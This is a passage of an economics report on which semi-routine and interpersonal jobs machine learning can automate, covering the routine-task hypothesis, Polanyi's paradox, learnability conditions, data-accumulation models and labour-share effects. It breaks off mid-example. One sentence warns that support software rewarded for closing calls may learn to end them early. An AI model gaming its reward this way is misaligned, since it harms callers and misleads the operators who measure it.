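# Which jobs become automatable once machines can learn loosely structured tasks

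## Tasks, jobs and the routine-task hypothesis

For about two decades, economists have explained which work machines take over from people mainly through the routine-task hypothesis, which holds that computers do the tasks whose rules a programmer can write down and people keep the rest. Machine learning needs no written rules, because the computer learns a task from examples and feedback. Much of the work the hypothesis leaves to people may therefore be automatable, including driving, packing, cleaning, answering support calls and perhaps caring for people.

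The routine-task hypothesis explains why computers took over payrolls early in their commercial history while hotel cleaning stayed with people. A payroll clerk multiplies hours by a rate, adds overtime, takes off tax and writes the cheque, following the same rules for every employee. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the MIT economist David Autor (2014) describes a computer running a payroll as a simulation of what people once did by nearly identical procedures. Nobody has such a procedure for cleaning a hotel room. One guest leaves wet towels on the bed and a charger behind the lamp, while the next moves the armchair and leaves half a sandwich that may or may not be rubbish. Most adults can learn to clean the room quickly, so how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer. As late as 2014, Autor listed cleaning among the jobs that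 presented "daunting challenges for automation".

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a unit of work with an output, such as one correct pay slip or one made bed. A job is a bundle of tasks. A hotel housekeeper makes beds, scrubs baths, restocks soap, reports broken lamps and answers guests' questions, and a machine may be able to do only one of these. Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, distinguish a task from a skill, which is the capability a worker applies to it. The distinction matters because workers with the same skills move between tasks when technology or wages change.

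From here on, automation means a machine does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation means a machine helps a worker do it. IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?* gives examples of both from hospitals. Bedside machines now monitor patients and dispense medicine, which nurses used to do, while surgeons still perform nearly all operations, with tools that make them faster and safer. Nurses and surgeons both still have jobs, but the tasks in those jobs have changed.

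In this literature, a routine task is one that a person or a machine can do by following explicit rules that someone could write down in advance, such as computing pay slips. Making forty beds a day is monotonous but not routine in this sense, because no one has written rules for every state in which a guest may leave a bed. A task is loosely structured if it has a recognisable goal but no complete set of written rules, because the cases vary. In this report, "semi-routine work" means work whose goal repeats while the objects, places or people vary from case to case, as in cleaning hotel rooms or answering support calls. The term is not part of any standard classification. Interpersonal work depends for its output on dealing with another person, as in selling, interviewing, teaching or caring. These categories overlap, since a support call is both semi-routine and interpersonal.

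Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do or speed up a job's tasks, not a prediction of job loss. A radiologist is highly exposed to software that reads scans, but the software may leave the radiologist more time for unusual cases and for patients. It also matters whether exposure is measured for a task or for a whole job. Demirer and Horton, economists who model how firms divide steps between people and AI, derive predictions for each level. Researchers who measure exposure usually take their list of each job's tasks from O*NET, the US government database that describes about 900 occupations through some 18,000 to 19,000 task statements. One statement in the entry for housekeepers, for example, covers restocking a room's linen, glasses and bathroom items. O*NET's predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, supplied the evidence for the routine-task hypothesis.

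### The 2003 hypothesis and its evidence

By the late 1990s economists knew that industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, and they commonly interpreted this as "skill-biased technical change". Critics complained that the term only labels a correlation. In response, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked what computers do. They argue that a computer, like the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards, follows stored instructions that specify its action at each contingency. It can replace workers in tasks for which such instructions exist, and in other tasks it can help people whose work depends on calculation and information by supplying both cheaply.

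Crossing routine and non-routine work with cognitive and manual work gives four cells, which the authors filled as follows.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (bank tellers). Computers substitute for workers on a large scale. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers strongly complement workers. |
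| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers substitute for workers on a large scale. | Janitorial services, truck driving. Little scope for computers to replace workers or to help them. |

(Truck driving did not sit securely in its cell for long: by 2014 Autor was already counting driving among the activities that computers had begun to enter.)

The formal model is small. Output Q comes from routine labour L_R, computer capital C and non-routine labour L_N:

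Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The equation adds computers and routine labour together, so a unit of one replaces a unit of the other. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so more routine input from either source makes non-routine workers more productive. The only change from outside the model is the falling price of computer capital, which lowers the wage for a unit of routine work one for one. Firms then use more routine input, but all of the increase comes from computers, because workers at the margin move to non-routine tasks, where relative pay has risen. The equation is meant to cover routine work and non-routine cognitive work. It leaves out non-routine manual work, on the expectation that computers would neither replace much of it nor make it much more productive, so cleaning and driving appear in the grid but not in the model.

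To test the idea, the authors needed to know what people did at work in different years. Department of Labor examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales for the *Dictionary*, and the authors used five of these scales as stand-ins for types of task. Mathematical demands stood for non-routine analytic tasks, and responsibility for "direction, control, and planning" stood for non-routine interactive ones. Working to set limits, tolerances or standards represented routine cognitive tasks, finger dexterity represented routine manual ones, and coordination of eye, hand and foot represented non-routine manual ones. They joined the ratings to census and labour-force survey records from 1960 to 1998 and expressed each score as a percentile of the 1960 distribution, so the 1960 average is 50.

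Between 1970 and 1998, the average for interactive work rose by 11.5 points and the average for analytic work by 6.8, while routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 and routine manual work by 4.3. Both routine averages had risen during the 1960s. Non-routine manual work declined in every decade, which the authors took as evidence neither for nor against their hypothesis.

A shift away from routine work could have many causes, and the evidence that computers were one of them comes from where the shift occurred. An industry whose routine share of work was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked, on average, 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997, though the routine share explains only a tenth of the variation among the 140 industries. Industries that computerised quickly also moved from routine to non-routine cognitive tasks faster than others in the 1970s, 1980s and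 1990s, but Autor and colleagues found no significant relation for the 1960s. They found the same shift among workers with equal schooling, most clearly among high-school graduates and people with some college, so the growing supply of college graduates cannot be the whole cause.

The shift also happened within occupations. In 1976 the Labor Department's careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers; in 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Between the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary*, routine cognitive work declined most in the occupations where computer use grew most. Routine manual work within occupations showed no such pattern.

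The paper's most cited figure comes from its abstract, which puts the model's share of the rise in relative demand for college graduates at 60 percent for 1970 to 1998. The calculations in the body give 20 to 25 percent for that period, counting the task shifts that computer investment predicts and that come from workers moving between occupations. The paper also gives a range of 60 to 90 percent, but this covers 1980 to 1998 and includes changes within occupations, which make up almost 40 percent of the computer contribution. The low end of that range assumes that firms can swap graduates for other workers about as easily as most studies estimate, and the high end assumes that they cannot swap them at all. An earlier draft by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001), under the same title, gave 30 to 40 percent for 1970 to 1998. A safer summary is that the model explains a fifth to a quarter of the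 rise from 1970 to 1998, and more than half of the rise from 1980 to 1998. Even these estimates treat computerisation as an outside cause, when firms in fact choose their computers and their division of tasks together. Autor, Levy and Murnane call the exercise illustrative.

The measures are also rough. The *Dictionary* had thin coverage of service jobs, and its finger-dexterity scale, used as a proxy for routine manual work, covers both attaching the hands of watches and packing fruit and eggs for shipment. When the authors replaced their chosen scales with broader composites, the shifts kept the same direction but their size changed, and the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s.

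### Job polarization

The hypothesis became best known as an explanation of job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs at the expense of those in the middle. The term comes from a 2003 working paper by the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning. Under the hypothesis, computers reduce employment in middle-paid jobs such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production because they take over routine tasks, which are concentrated there. Computers help professionals and managers, whose work involves more problem-solving and persuasion. They have little effect on cleaning, serving food and home care, which pay poorly and require continual adjustment to places and people.

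Autor reports that four middle-skill groups (sales, office and administrative work, production, and operators and labourers) accounted for 60 percent of American employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. The employment share of middle-paid occupations also fell in each of 16 European Union economies between 1993 and 2010, by between 4.9 percentage points in Portugal and 14.9 in Ireland. Declines in so many countries suggest a common cause, and computers are an obvious candidate.

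The main doubt about job polarization is whether low-paid work grew. Statistical agencies revise the occupation codes every decade or so, and some of the apparent growth may come from those revisions. Hunt and Nunn, in *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, find that the share of employment in low-wage occupations trended upward only from 2002 to 2012, and they attribute the earlier growth to changes in the codes. When they group workers by their own wages instead of by occupation, the top group grows strongly and the bottom group shrinks slightly. By that measure the middle also shrank, but on balance workers moved up out of it. Hunt and Nunn conclude that the timing rules out computers as the joint cause of polarization and rising wage inequality. *Job Polarization in the U.S* also makes the codes consistent over time, using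 two methods, and the contrast between the 1980s and a polarizing 1990s disappears.

Autor acknowledges further problems for the hypothesis after 2000. Professional and managerial employment should have kept growing, but its growth slowed sharply. American investment in computers and software, the supposed cause of the shifts in employment, fell from almost 5 percent of national output in 2000 to 3.5 percent in early 2014. He suspects that the collapse of the technology bubble, the financial crisis and competition from Chinese imports explain these changes better than a new wave of automation does.

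The evidence that middle-paid jobs have shrunk looks stronger than the evidence that low-paid jobs have grown, and the evidence linking either change to computers is weakest after 2000. This does not refute the claim that computers take over routine tasks, because low-paid services can grow or fail to grow for other reasons, such as rising incomes or a surplus of job-seekers. Changes in occupation codes could in principle affect the 2003 estimates too, but when Autor and colleagues scored the 1970 census under both the older and newer codes, the averages differed by less than one point on every measure.

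### Polanyi's paradox

A computer can run a payroll for thousands of people but cannot make a bed, because making a bed relies on what economists call tacit knowledge, or know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." A driver, for example, cannot pass on the skill of driving through a lecture on the theory of the motor car. Conventional programming requires telling a machine exactly what to do, so programmers cannot write the rules for a task when people cannot say how they do it. Autor called this limit Polanyi's paradox.

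Even tasks that no one thinks of as skilled can be hard to program. Autor's examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl and recognising a chair. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but many chairs lack arms or a back. If those features are optional, tables also fit the definition. A schoolchild can easily tell chairs from tables but could not state the rule for doing so.

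Autor also suggests why engineers automated arithmetic and logic first. People invented formal reasoning for formal problems, so its rules were explicit from the start. Sight, balance, speech and common sense evolved, and people use them without having worked out their rules. An engineer would have to reverse-engineer these abilities before programming them.

Before machines could learn, the one good way engineers had around this was to change the surroundings until the task became routine. Autor calls this environmental control. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where each car arrives in the same position, but people replace broken windscreens because each broken frame is different. The warehouse robots of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, carry racks of shelves across a flat floor to workers, who pick out the varied goods by hand. A workplace arranged so that little varies,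 such as a factory line, is called a structured environment, while places like streets and homes are unstructured.

So "routine" describes a task in a particular setting. The 2003 grid lists "picking or sorting" as a routine manual task, which is fair for identical parts on a production line. But in 2014 Autor judged that no viable robot could match the people who picked thousands of different products from warehouse shelves, because the work required recognising objects and handling them deftly. The variety of objects decides whether picking is routine or non-routine, and semi-routine work lies on the boundary between the two.

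Autor and colleagues did not present the boundary as permanent. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and noted that pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, was under development but had so far played little part. Machine learning addresses the paradox directly, because a system that infers a procedure from examples does not need anyone to state it.

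### When the machine gets the task

Being able to do a task is only part of the matter. Economists now commonly model production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives to a worker or to a machine, and in the simplest version the cheaper one gets it. Cost here means cost per unit of output. If r is what an hour of the machine costs, w what an hour of the worker costs, and a_M and a_L the units that each turns out in an hour, the machine gets the task when

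r / a_M < w / a_L.

An invented example shows how the rule works. A cleaner who costs a hotel $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour costs $10 a room. A robot that costs $12 an hour, including purchase, power and upkeep, and cleans one room an hour costs $12 a room. The hotel keeps the cleaner, although the robot can do the work. If the robot's hourly cost falls to $8, or if it cleans one and a half rooms an hour at the old cost, its cost per room drops to $8 and the hotel switches to the robot. As *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) points out, cheaper machines and better machines can both drive automation. The comparison has to be between rooms cleaned to the same standard, so if a person must redo one in ten of the robot's rooms, the robot's cost includes that person's time.

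If nobody can make a machine do a task, a_M is zero and the machine's cost per unit is infinite. This is how Polanyi's paradox enters the formula. The rules of payroll were already known, but the price of computers delayed its automation. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Autor cites, estimates that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since the days of manual computing. In the 2003 model, too, clerks kept routine work as long as their labour cost less than a computer doing the same work.

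The wage w in the formula is not fixed, because workers who lose one task compete for others. This competition can push w down, so that people keep some tasks machines would have taken over at the old wage. For this reason, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, stress comparative advantage, meaning what each worker or machine does relatively best. In their model, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a single task but imperfect substitutes across the economy, because each specialises. Acemoglu and Autor also consider competition from workers abroad, who can answer support calls or handle accounts but cannot do work that has to happen on site, such as making beds.

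A firm also has to spend money before the machine produces anything, because it must study the task, simplify it and fit the machine to it. According to IZA World of Labor, this investment pays best where the task is well defined and stays the same for years. A payroll program written for one company needs modest changes to serve the next, but a cleaning robot tuned to one hotel's rooms may need fresh work for the hotel across the street. The fewer rooms that share the cost of that work, the higher r becomes.

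## What makes a task learnable by a machine

A firm has to know how much a machine can do in an hour to compare its cost with a worker's. Programmers could work this out for payroll once they had written down the rules, but for packing or cleaning it depends on how well a machine can learn the work, which economists have at times underestimated.

### Machines that do not copy people

Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, collected some of the wrong guesses about which tasks are hard to automate. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving in city traffic as an example of a task that computers could not yet do, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn listed taking restaurant orders as a hard task, and later that year the American chains Chili's and Applebee's announced they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In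 2015 Autor's example of a hard task was naming a bird from a brief glimpse, and an app could do it by the end of that year.

Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, compares two explanations of how machines can do tasks whose rules people can't state. The first, from Autor and others, keeps the routine-task hypothesis but treats these tasks as more routine than previously thought, because a computer can work out the unspoken rules people follow by studying many examples. Susskind instead argues that machines can follow rules no person has ever used, so it hardly matters whether people can state theirs. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million possible moves a second. A revised version, *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018), adds the example of AlphaGo, the Google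 DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, which expert players had long considered an awful move, and it won the game.

Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if someone can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not that routine resembles the way a person does it. This definition alone predicts very little, since it is close to the claim that machines can do whatever machines can do. It needs a list of the features that make a task routinisable.

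His examples are also uneven, and the bird app is the clearest of the three. He acknowledges that the driverless cars of 2005 had a low level of autonomy, and well over a decade passed before Waymo sold rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. The restaurant tablet avoids the hard part of the waiter's task, understanding a spoken order, by having customers enter their orders themselves.

In 2014 Autor thought that tasks requiring flexibility, judgment and common sense would stay very hard to automate, and he used chair recognition to explain why. A program trained on thousands of labelled pictures may recognise most chairs, but an object is a chair because somebody made it for sitting on. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, and a person rules it out by considering how a human body would sit on it. He reported that computer scientists disagreed about whether more data would solve this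 problem. Some suspected that machine learning would be right on average but miss the most informative exceptions.

Ten years later, Autor had changed his view. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" and says it is weak at facts, numbers and rules, the old strengths of computers. Susskind's view has therefore held up better for work with words and images. Autor's earlier caution held up longer for work with the hands, though robot makers now claim near-perfect results on single simple tasks.

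### Simplify the task or learn it

Autor described two ways to automate tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. One is to control the environment, and the other is to let a machine learn from examples. Both are possible in a warehouse that has to ship items as different as a jar of honey, a T-shirt and a phone cable.

The Kiva system uses the first approach. Its robots bring the racks that hold the three items to a packing station, where a laser pointer shows a worker which item to take. Workers still do everything that requires sight and dexterity, but only at two fixed points, one for stocking and one for packing.

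The second way is to leave the goods as varied as they are. Engineers record many successful picks, pair the camera images with the arm's movements, and train a model to produce the movement from the image, without writing rules for gripping particular items such as a T-shirt. They then test the model on goods that were not in the recordings.

Keeping a robot's workplace the same reduces the variety of training it needs. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots handled new objects and new places better as the number of objects and places in their training grew, roughly following a power law. Adding demonstrations with the same objects in the same places produced no such clear pattern. If a warehouse brings every rack to one station with the same lighting, the robot's training needs to vary only the goods.

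Google's driverless car of 2014 also mixed the two. It compared its sensor readings with maps that engineers had prepared by hand, and it called on its human operator when it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic. Autor therefore called it "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks". Susskind uses the same car to argue the opposite, since a human driver needs no such map and the machine was therefore driving in its own way. Both are right about the car, but they disagree over whether a machine that needs prepared surroundings has really taken over the task. For the driver's job, the answer depends on how many roads are worth preparing.

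### Conditions for learning

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) provides the list that Susskind's idea needs, with eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The criteria mainly concern supervised learning, in which a system learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and learns from a reward signal that measures their success. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rewrites the conditions for this method and uses them to score occupations. Five conditions matter most for semi-routine and interpersonal work.

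The oldest requirement is a large supply of examples. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wanted digital records that pair, say, a patient's file with the right diagnosis. They noted that firms can get such records by monitoring existing work, paying people to label data or simulating the problem. General models have since cut the number of examples that each new task needs. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports success rates above 99 percent on several simple tasks after about one hour of robot data for each. But that hour came on top of a very large stock of general data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the previous model had already learned from 270,000 hours of recorded handling in homes, warehouses and workplaces.

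The result must also be checkable. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell observed that machine learning works when people can describe the goal clearly, even if they cannot say how best to reach it. Loosely structured tasks fit that description, so machines can learn them once the programmer has a rule for judging the result rather than for doing the task. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink place tasks on a range from computer code, which either compiles or does not, to psychotherapy, whose results professionals dispute. Newer training methods have made more of the tasks between these extremes learnable, because a second model can now grade an answer against a written rubric.

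Firms also have to pay for checking after training. In the model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a firm automates a task only if both producing the output by machine and having a person verify it are cheap enough. Computing power keeps growing, but the supply of experienced people's time for spotting mistakes does not. A warehouse scale shows within a second that honey is missing from a box, while a badly drafted contract may look fine until the parties have a dispute.

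Machines learn a task more easily when feedback on each step comes quickly, before many more steps have been taken. Long chains of reasoning are a much weaker barrier than they were in 2017, when Brynjolfsson and Mitchell advised against tasks that require them and cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule that machines can probably do whatever takes a person less than a second of thought. Since then, developers have learned to reward the intermediate steps of long tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites measurements in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. Slow outcomes are still a barrier. For example, an employer may need a year to learn whether an interviewer picked the right candidate.

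Learning by trial and error also requires a setting where failure does little harm. Go and chess were ideal, because a computer can simulate them perfectly and play itself millions of times. For office work, start-ups build virtual workplaces with an email inbox, a messaging account and a web browser. For physical work, a firm can simulate the robot or let a real one practise. A robot in a fenced cell can drop parcels all night at little cost, but it cannot learn to lift frail patients by practising on them, because its mistakes would injure them.

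Finally, the task has to tolerate some error, since learned systems work by statistics and almost never reach 100 percent accuracy. An error rate of 1 percent may be acceptable in packing orders, where a retailer can refund the customer, but not in moving people from bed to wheelchair, where it would mean ten accidents in every thousand transfers.

Two of the other criteria still matter in borderline cases. A task should not change faster than new data arrives, and it should not require a detailed explanation of each decision, as refusing a loan may. The last criterion, that a task should need no special dexterity, reflected the limits of robots in 2017, which Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attributed more to mechanical hardware than to learning. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink score physical tasks at zero only because their index covers training in software.

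### Text, demonstrations and trial and error

Language models are first trained on text that people wrote for other reasons, so a vast store of examples already existed. That text includes many apologies, instructions and explanations of refund policies, and a company can add transcripts of its own calls. It also includes descriptions of how to wrap a vase, but no record of the pressures and corrections involved. This is a large part of why automation came to call-centre work earlier than to hotel housekeeping.

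A machine can learn from demonstrations by copying people at work. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell describe a "learning apprentice", a program that assists workers and stores their decisions as training data. By pooling many workers' decisions, it may outperform each of them, but the group's skill still limits it unless it also has an independent record of the right answers. For example, programs that learned to diagnose skin cancer from biopsy results became more accurate than doctors.

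Learning by trial and error requires no demonstrator. The first AlphaGo studied 30 million moves by expert players, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained only on games against itself, for three days. The company Humanoid is trying something similar with robots on production tasks, and reports in *KinetIQ Ascend* that success rises with practice time. Its simulated robots reach 100 percent success. Humanoid says its real robots are following the same trend, but this is a projection and so weaker evidence than a finished run.

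Developers commonly combine the methods, starting with broad data and finishing with practice. Practice adds a risk because the machine learns whatever the signal rewards. If a support line rewards its software for closing calls, the software may learn to end them early.

### Data-driven automation

The conditions describe a task at one moment. Farboodi and colleagues, three economists at MIT, model what happens as data builds up. In their model work on a task produces data, the data makes machines more productive at it, and at some point the machine becomes cheaper than the worker. Output of task i is

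y_i = ψ^L × l + ψ_i^K × k,

where l is labour, k is capital (machines), and the two ψ terms give the output of one unit of each. Because the equation adds the two, a task goes to whichever is cheaper per unit of output, the same cost rule as before. The new part is the machine's productivity:

ψ_i^K = f_i × A_i^η, with η between 0 and 1.

A_i is the data that is useful for task i. The exponent η sets the returns to data. Doubling the data multiplies productivity by 2^η, which is a gain of 41 percent if η is 0.5 and 15 percent if it is 0.2. The factor f_i measures how readily a system can gain skill at the task from data, and it is high for tasks with dense rewards and checkable results.

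A third equation closes the loop. The data on a task at time t is the starting stock plus everything produced since:

D_i(t) = D_i(0) + the sum of all y_i up to t.

The paper assumes that training data accumulates whether people or machines do the work, so workers help to train their replacements. This is optimistic about automation, because a person packing boxes leaves no usable record unless the employer films or measures the work. The paper treats this as a "cold start" problem, which firms currently overcome by paying people to produce training data.

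If tasks are ordered from easiest to hardest for machines, a boundary separates the tasks machines do from those people do. Whether machines eventually do every task depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace the output of one task with more of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so picking more parcels does not make up for failing to deliver them.

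If each task learns only from its own data and σ is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually take over every task. Either the lagging tasks hold back the rest, and so keep attracting machines and gathering data, or diminishing returns stop the leading tasks from pulling ahead permanently. If σ is greater than 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, automation stalls partway. Buyers switch to what machines already do well, which draws still more machines and data to those tasks, and the set of automated tasks can even shrink. With η at 0.2, the value used in the simulations, the dividing line is σ = 5. Machines end up learning the tasks that the economy cannot do without. Long-run wages level off under full automation but keep growing under partial automation.

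With spillovers between tasks, A_i becomes a weighted sum of the data from all tasks, and the weights measure how much each task's data helps with task i. Recordings of packing may help a robot stock shelves, and stocking shelves may help it put away laundry. If chains like this connect every task to every other strongly enough, machines eventually take over all of them, whatever σ and η are. Automation can still be uneven along the way. Farboodi and colleagues describe a core, such as software, whose tasks feed data mainly to one another. Stronger learning inside the core can delay automation elsewhere, because machines become so valuable in the core.

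The last tasks are automated slowly, even where full automation is certain. Suppose the number of machines and workers is fixed. A machine's output grows with D^η, where D is the accumulated data. That output is also the new data, so D eventually grows like t^(1/(1−η)) and productivity like t^(η/(1−η)). At the boundary, a task costs the same whether a machine or a person does it, so the economy makes about as much of the last machine-made task as of the first one done by hand. As machines make more, the same workforce has to make more of each of its tasks, which it can do only by concentrating on fewer tasks. The share of tasks left to people therefore shrinks as t^(−η/(1−η)). If η is 0.2, the share halves only when the total running time has grown sixteenfold, and if η is 0.5, it halves when that time has doubled. People keep these last tasks, even those a machine could do, because machines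 are worth more elsewhere.

This slowness depends on the stock of machines being fixed. In a version of the model where all tasks are alike and households can save and invest in more machines, the economy reaches full automation in finite time. The model also equates a machine's economic productivity with the inverse of its prediction error, which the paper calls a "substantial" assumption.

### How much data a packing robot needs

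A hypothetical warehouse illustrates the loop. A worker costs $20 an hour and packs 60 items an hour. A robot costs $12 an hour and packs 20 items an hour at first, then 40 after training on more data.

| | Items an hour | Cost an hour | Cost an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 60 | $20 | 33.3 cents |
| Robot at first | 20 | $12 | 60 cents |
| Robot after more data | 40 | $12 | 30 cents |

The robot breaks even with the worker at 36 items an hour, when it is still a third slower. At that speed, its $12 hourly cost works out to 33.3 cents an item.

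Suppose the robot's model starts with data from a million packed items, each new item adds one unit of data, and the warehouse runs 100 robots. Doubling the robot's speed requires 2^(1/η) times as much data.

| Returns to data (η) | Data to break even | Data to reach 40 items an hour | Running time to reach 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 million items | 4 million items | 1,000 hours |
| 0.2 | 18.9 million items | 32 million items | about 9,400 hours |

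At the higher returns, the robots break even after six weeks of running day and night. At the lower, they take about thirteen months. Until then they cost more than workers would for the same items, about $213,000 more in the first case and $1.16 million in the second. A single warehouse might refuse to pay that, but a company with fifty warehouses, or a robot maker that pools its customers' data, can spread the cost. In the model, firms share all their data freely, so no firm counts the benefit of its data to others when deciding how much to produce.

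Research on robots gives a rough idea of the value of η. In *UniWAM* (2026), a robot model's error fell with the logarithm of its training hours, following the formula 0.03205 − 0.00302 × ln(hours). If productivity is the inverse of error, as Farboodi and colleagues assume, this implies an η of about 0.2 at 250 hours and nearly 0.5 at 5,000. The trend must break before about 41,000 hours, where the formula gives zero error, and lower prediction error does not necessarily mean more boxes an hour.

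Other results also show gains from more data, though not in every case. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), as video of people at work grew from 100 to 50,000 hours, success rose by about the same amount each time the data was multiplied by a given factor. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), real robots succeeded 55 percent of the time with no such video and 85 percent with 5,000 hours, over three tasks with 20 trials each. With the same kind of video labelled by hand motion instead, success rose to 75 percent at 3,000 hours and fell back to 55 at 5,000. Sixty trials leave room for chance, but a 20-point drop suggests that how developers use the video matters as well as the amount. In *UniWAM*, human video made robots worse until the training data reached about 1,000 hours.

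The invented warehouse example is also too optimistic because it counts every item equally. A robot learns little from repeatedly handling the same goods in the same place, so the extra three million items would have to include many new ones.

### Packing, cleaning, support calls and care

Packing meets the conditions best of the physical tasks. Scanners and scales check the result within seconds, a robot can practise behind a fence, and a crushed box costs a few dollars. Large warehouses repeat the task millions of times, so they can spread the cost of learning. But the stock keeps changing, so robots will probably take over the common, sturdy goods first, while people keep packing odd shapes and new arrivals until there is enough data on them.

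Anyone can recognise a clean bathroom, but no instrument measures cleanliness, so a person or a trained model with a camera has to judge it. Hotels rarely record how their staff work, and rooms differ from one building to the next. A robot can practise in an empty room, but a guest's room may have a laptop under the sheet. Cleaners' low pay also makes it harder for robots to compete on cost. In a later essay, *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind points to robots that fold laundry more productively than people but still cost more than a human cleaner. Cleaning open floors, which involves few objects and a simple goal, should be automated well before cleaning bedrooms.

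Data from support calls is already digital, and the work doesn't require a body. In 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell suggested training a chatbot on sales chats to learn which answers lead to a purchase. Developers can train the software on simulated customers, and many mistakes are easy to reverse. The reward signal is the hard part, because a firm can see at once that a call has ended but may need weeks to see whether the customer's problem has gone away, and some callers with a real grievance never ring back. Password resets and delivery questions are far better suited to machine learning than disputes in which the caller and the company disagree about what a good outcome would be.

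The tasks in care work vary the most in how easily machines can learn them. Notes, rotas and medication reminders resemble office tasks and are learnable for the same reasons. Washing, lifting and feeding are harder because the physical work varies, there is little room for error, and machines have nowhere to practise safely. Comfort and trust are also hard to learn because they have no agreed measure and build over months. Susskind cites Paro, a therapeutic toy seal, and the robot Pepper as signs that machines already share the burden of care in Japan. Both provide company, so neither tests harder tasks such as getting someone safely out of the bath.

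## What happens to a job when some of its tasks are automated

If software writes up a home care aide's visit notes, the aide still has to help clients out of the bath. The change may leave the aide with fewer hours, more clients or lower pay, depending on how many more visits people buy once a visit costs less, what the aide does with the time saved, and who else can now do the job. Economists have built models around each of these factors, and for some jobs the models predict opposite effects.

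### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

An industry's total wages equal the value it adds multiplied by workers' share of that value. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use this identity to separate three effects of technology.

The displacement effect lowers the workers' share because machines take over tasks that people did. In the model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, with those that favour people most at the top. Machines do every task up to a point I. In the simplest version, the workers' share is N − I. If N is 1 and I moves from 0.3 to 0.5, the share drops from 70 to 50 percent.

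The productivity effect, by contrast, raises demand for workers. Automation cuts costs, so the industry produces more and needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do. The more the firm saves, the larger this effect. A machine that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces displaces as many of them as a much cheaper one would, but it creates almost no new demand for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. They expect automation to help workers least where wages are low, because the firm then saves little. Cleaning, packing and care are all low-wage work, although low wages also give firms less reason to automate.

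New tasks raise N. If N rises to 1.1 while I stays at 0.5, the workers' share recovers to 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. As horse-drawn reapers spread through American farming, the workers' share of agricultural value fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Over the following decades people moved into factories, where new kinds of work helped raise the workers' share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They add that new work typically goes to different people; displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers.

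Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017 displacement sped up to 0.7 percent a year and new tasks slowed to 0.35 percent. They infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, not from direct observation of tasks. They count a fall that wages and the cost of capital can't explain as displacement, and an unexplained rise as new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained the power to raise prices and keep the profit, the resulting fall in labour share would be counted as automation.

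### How much more will customers buy?

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on demand. An office-cleaning company charges $100 for a visit that takes five hours at $20 an hour. Machines take over two of those hours at negligible cost. If wages stay fixed and the company passes on the whole saving, the price falls 40 percent, to $60.

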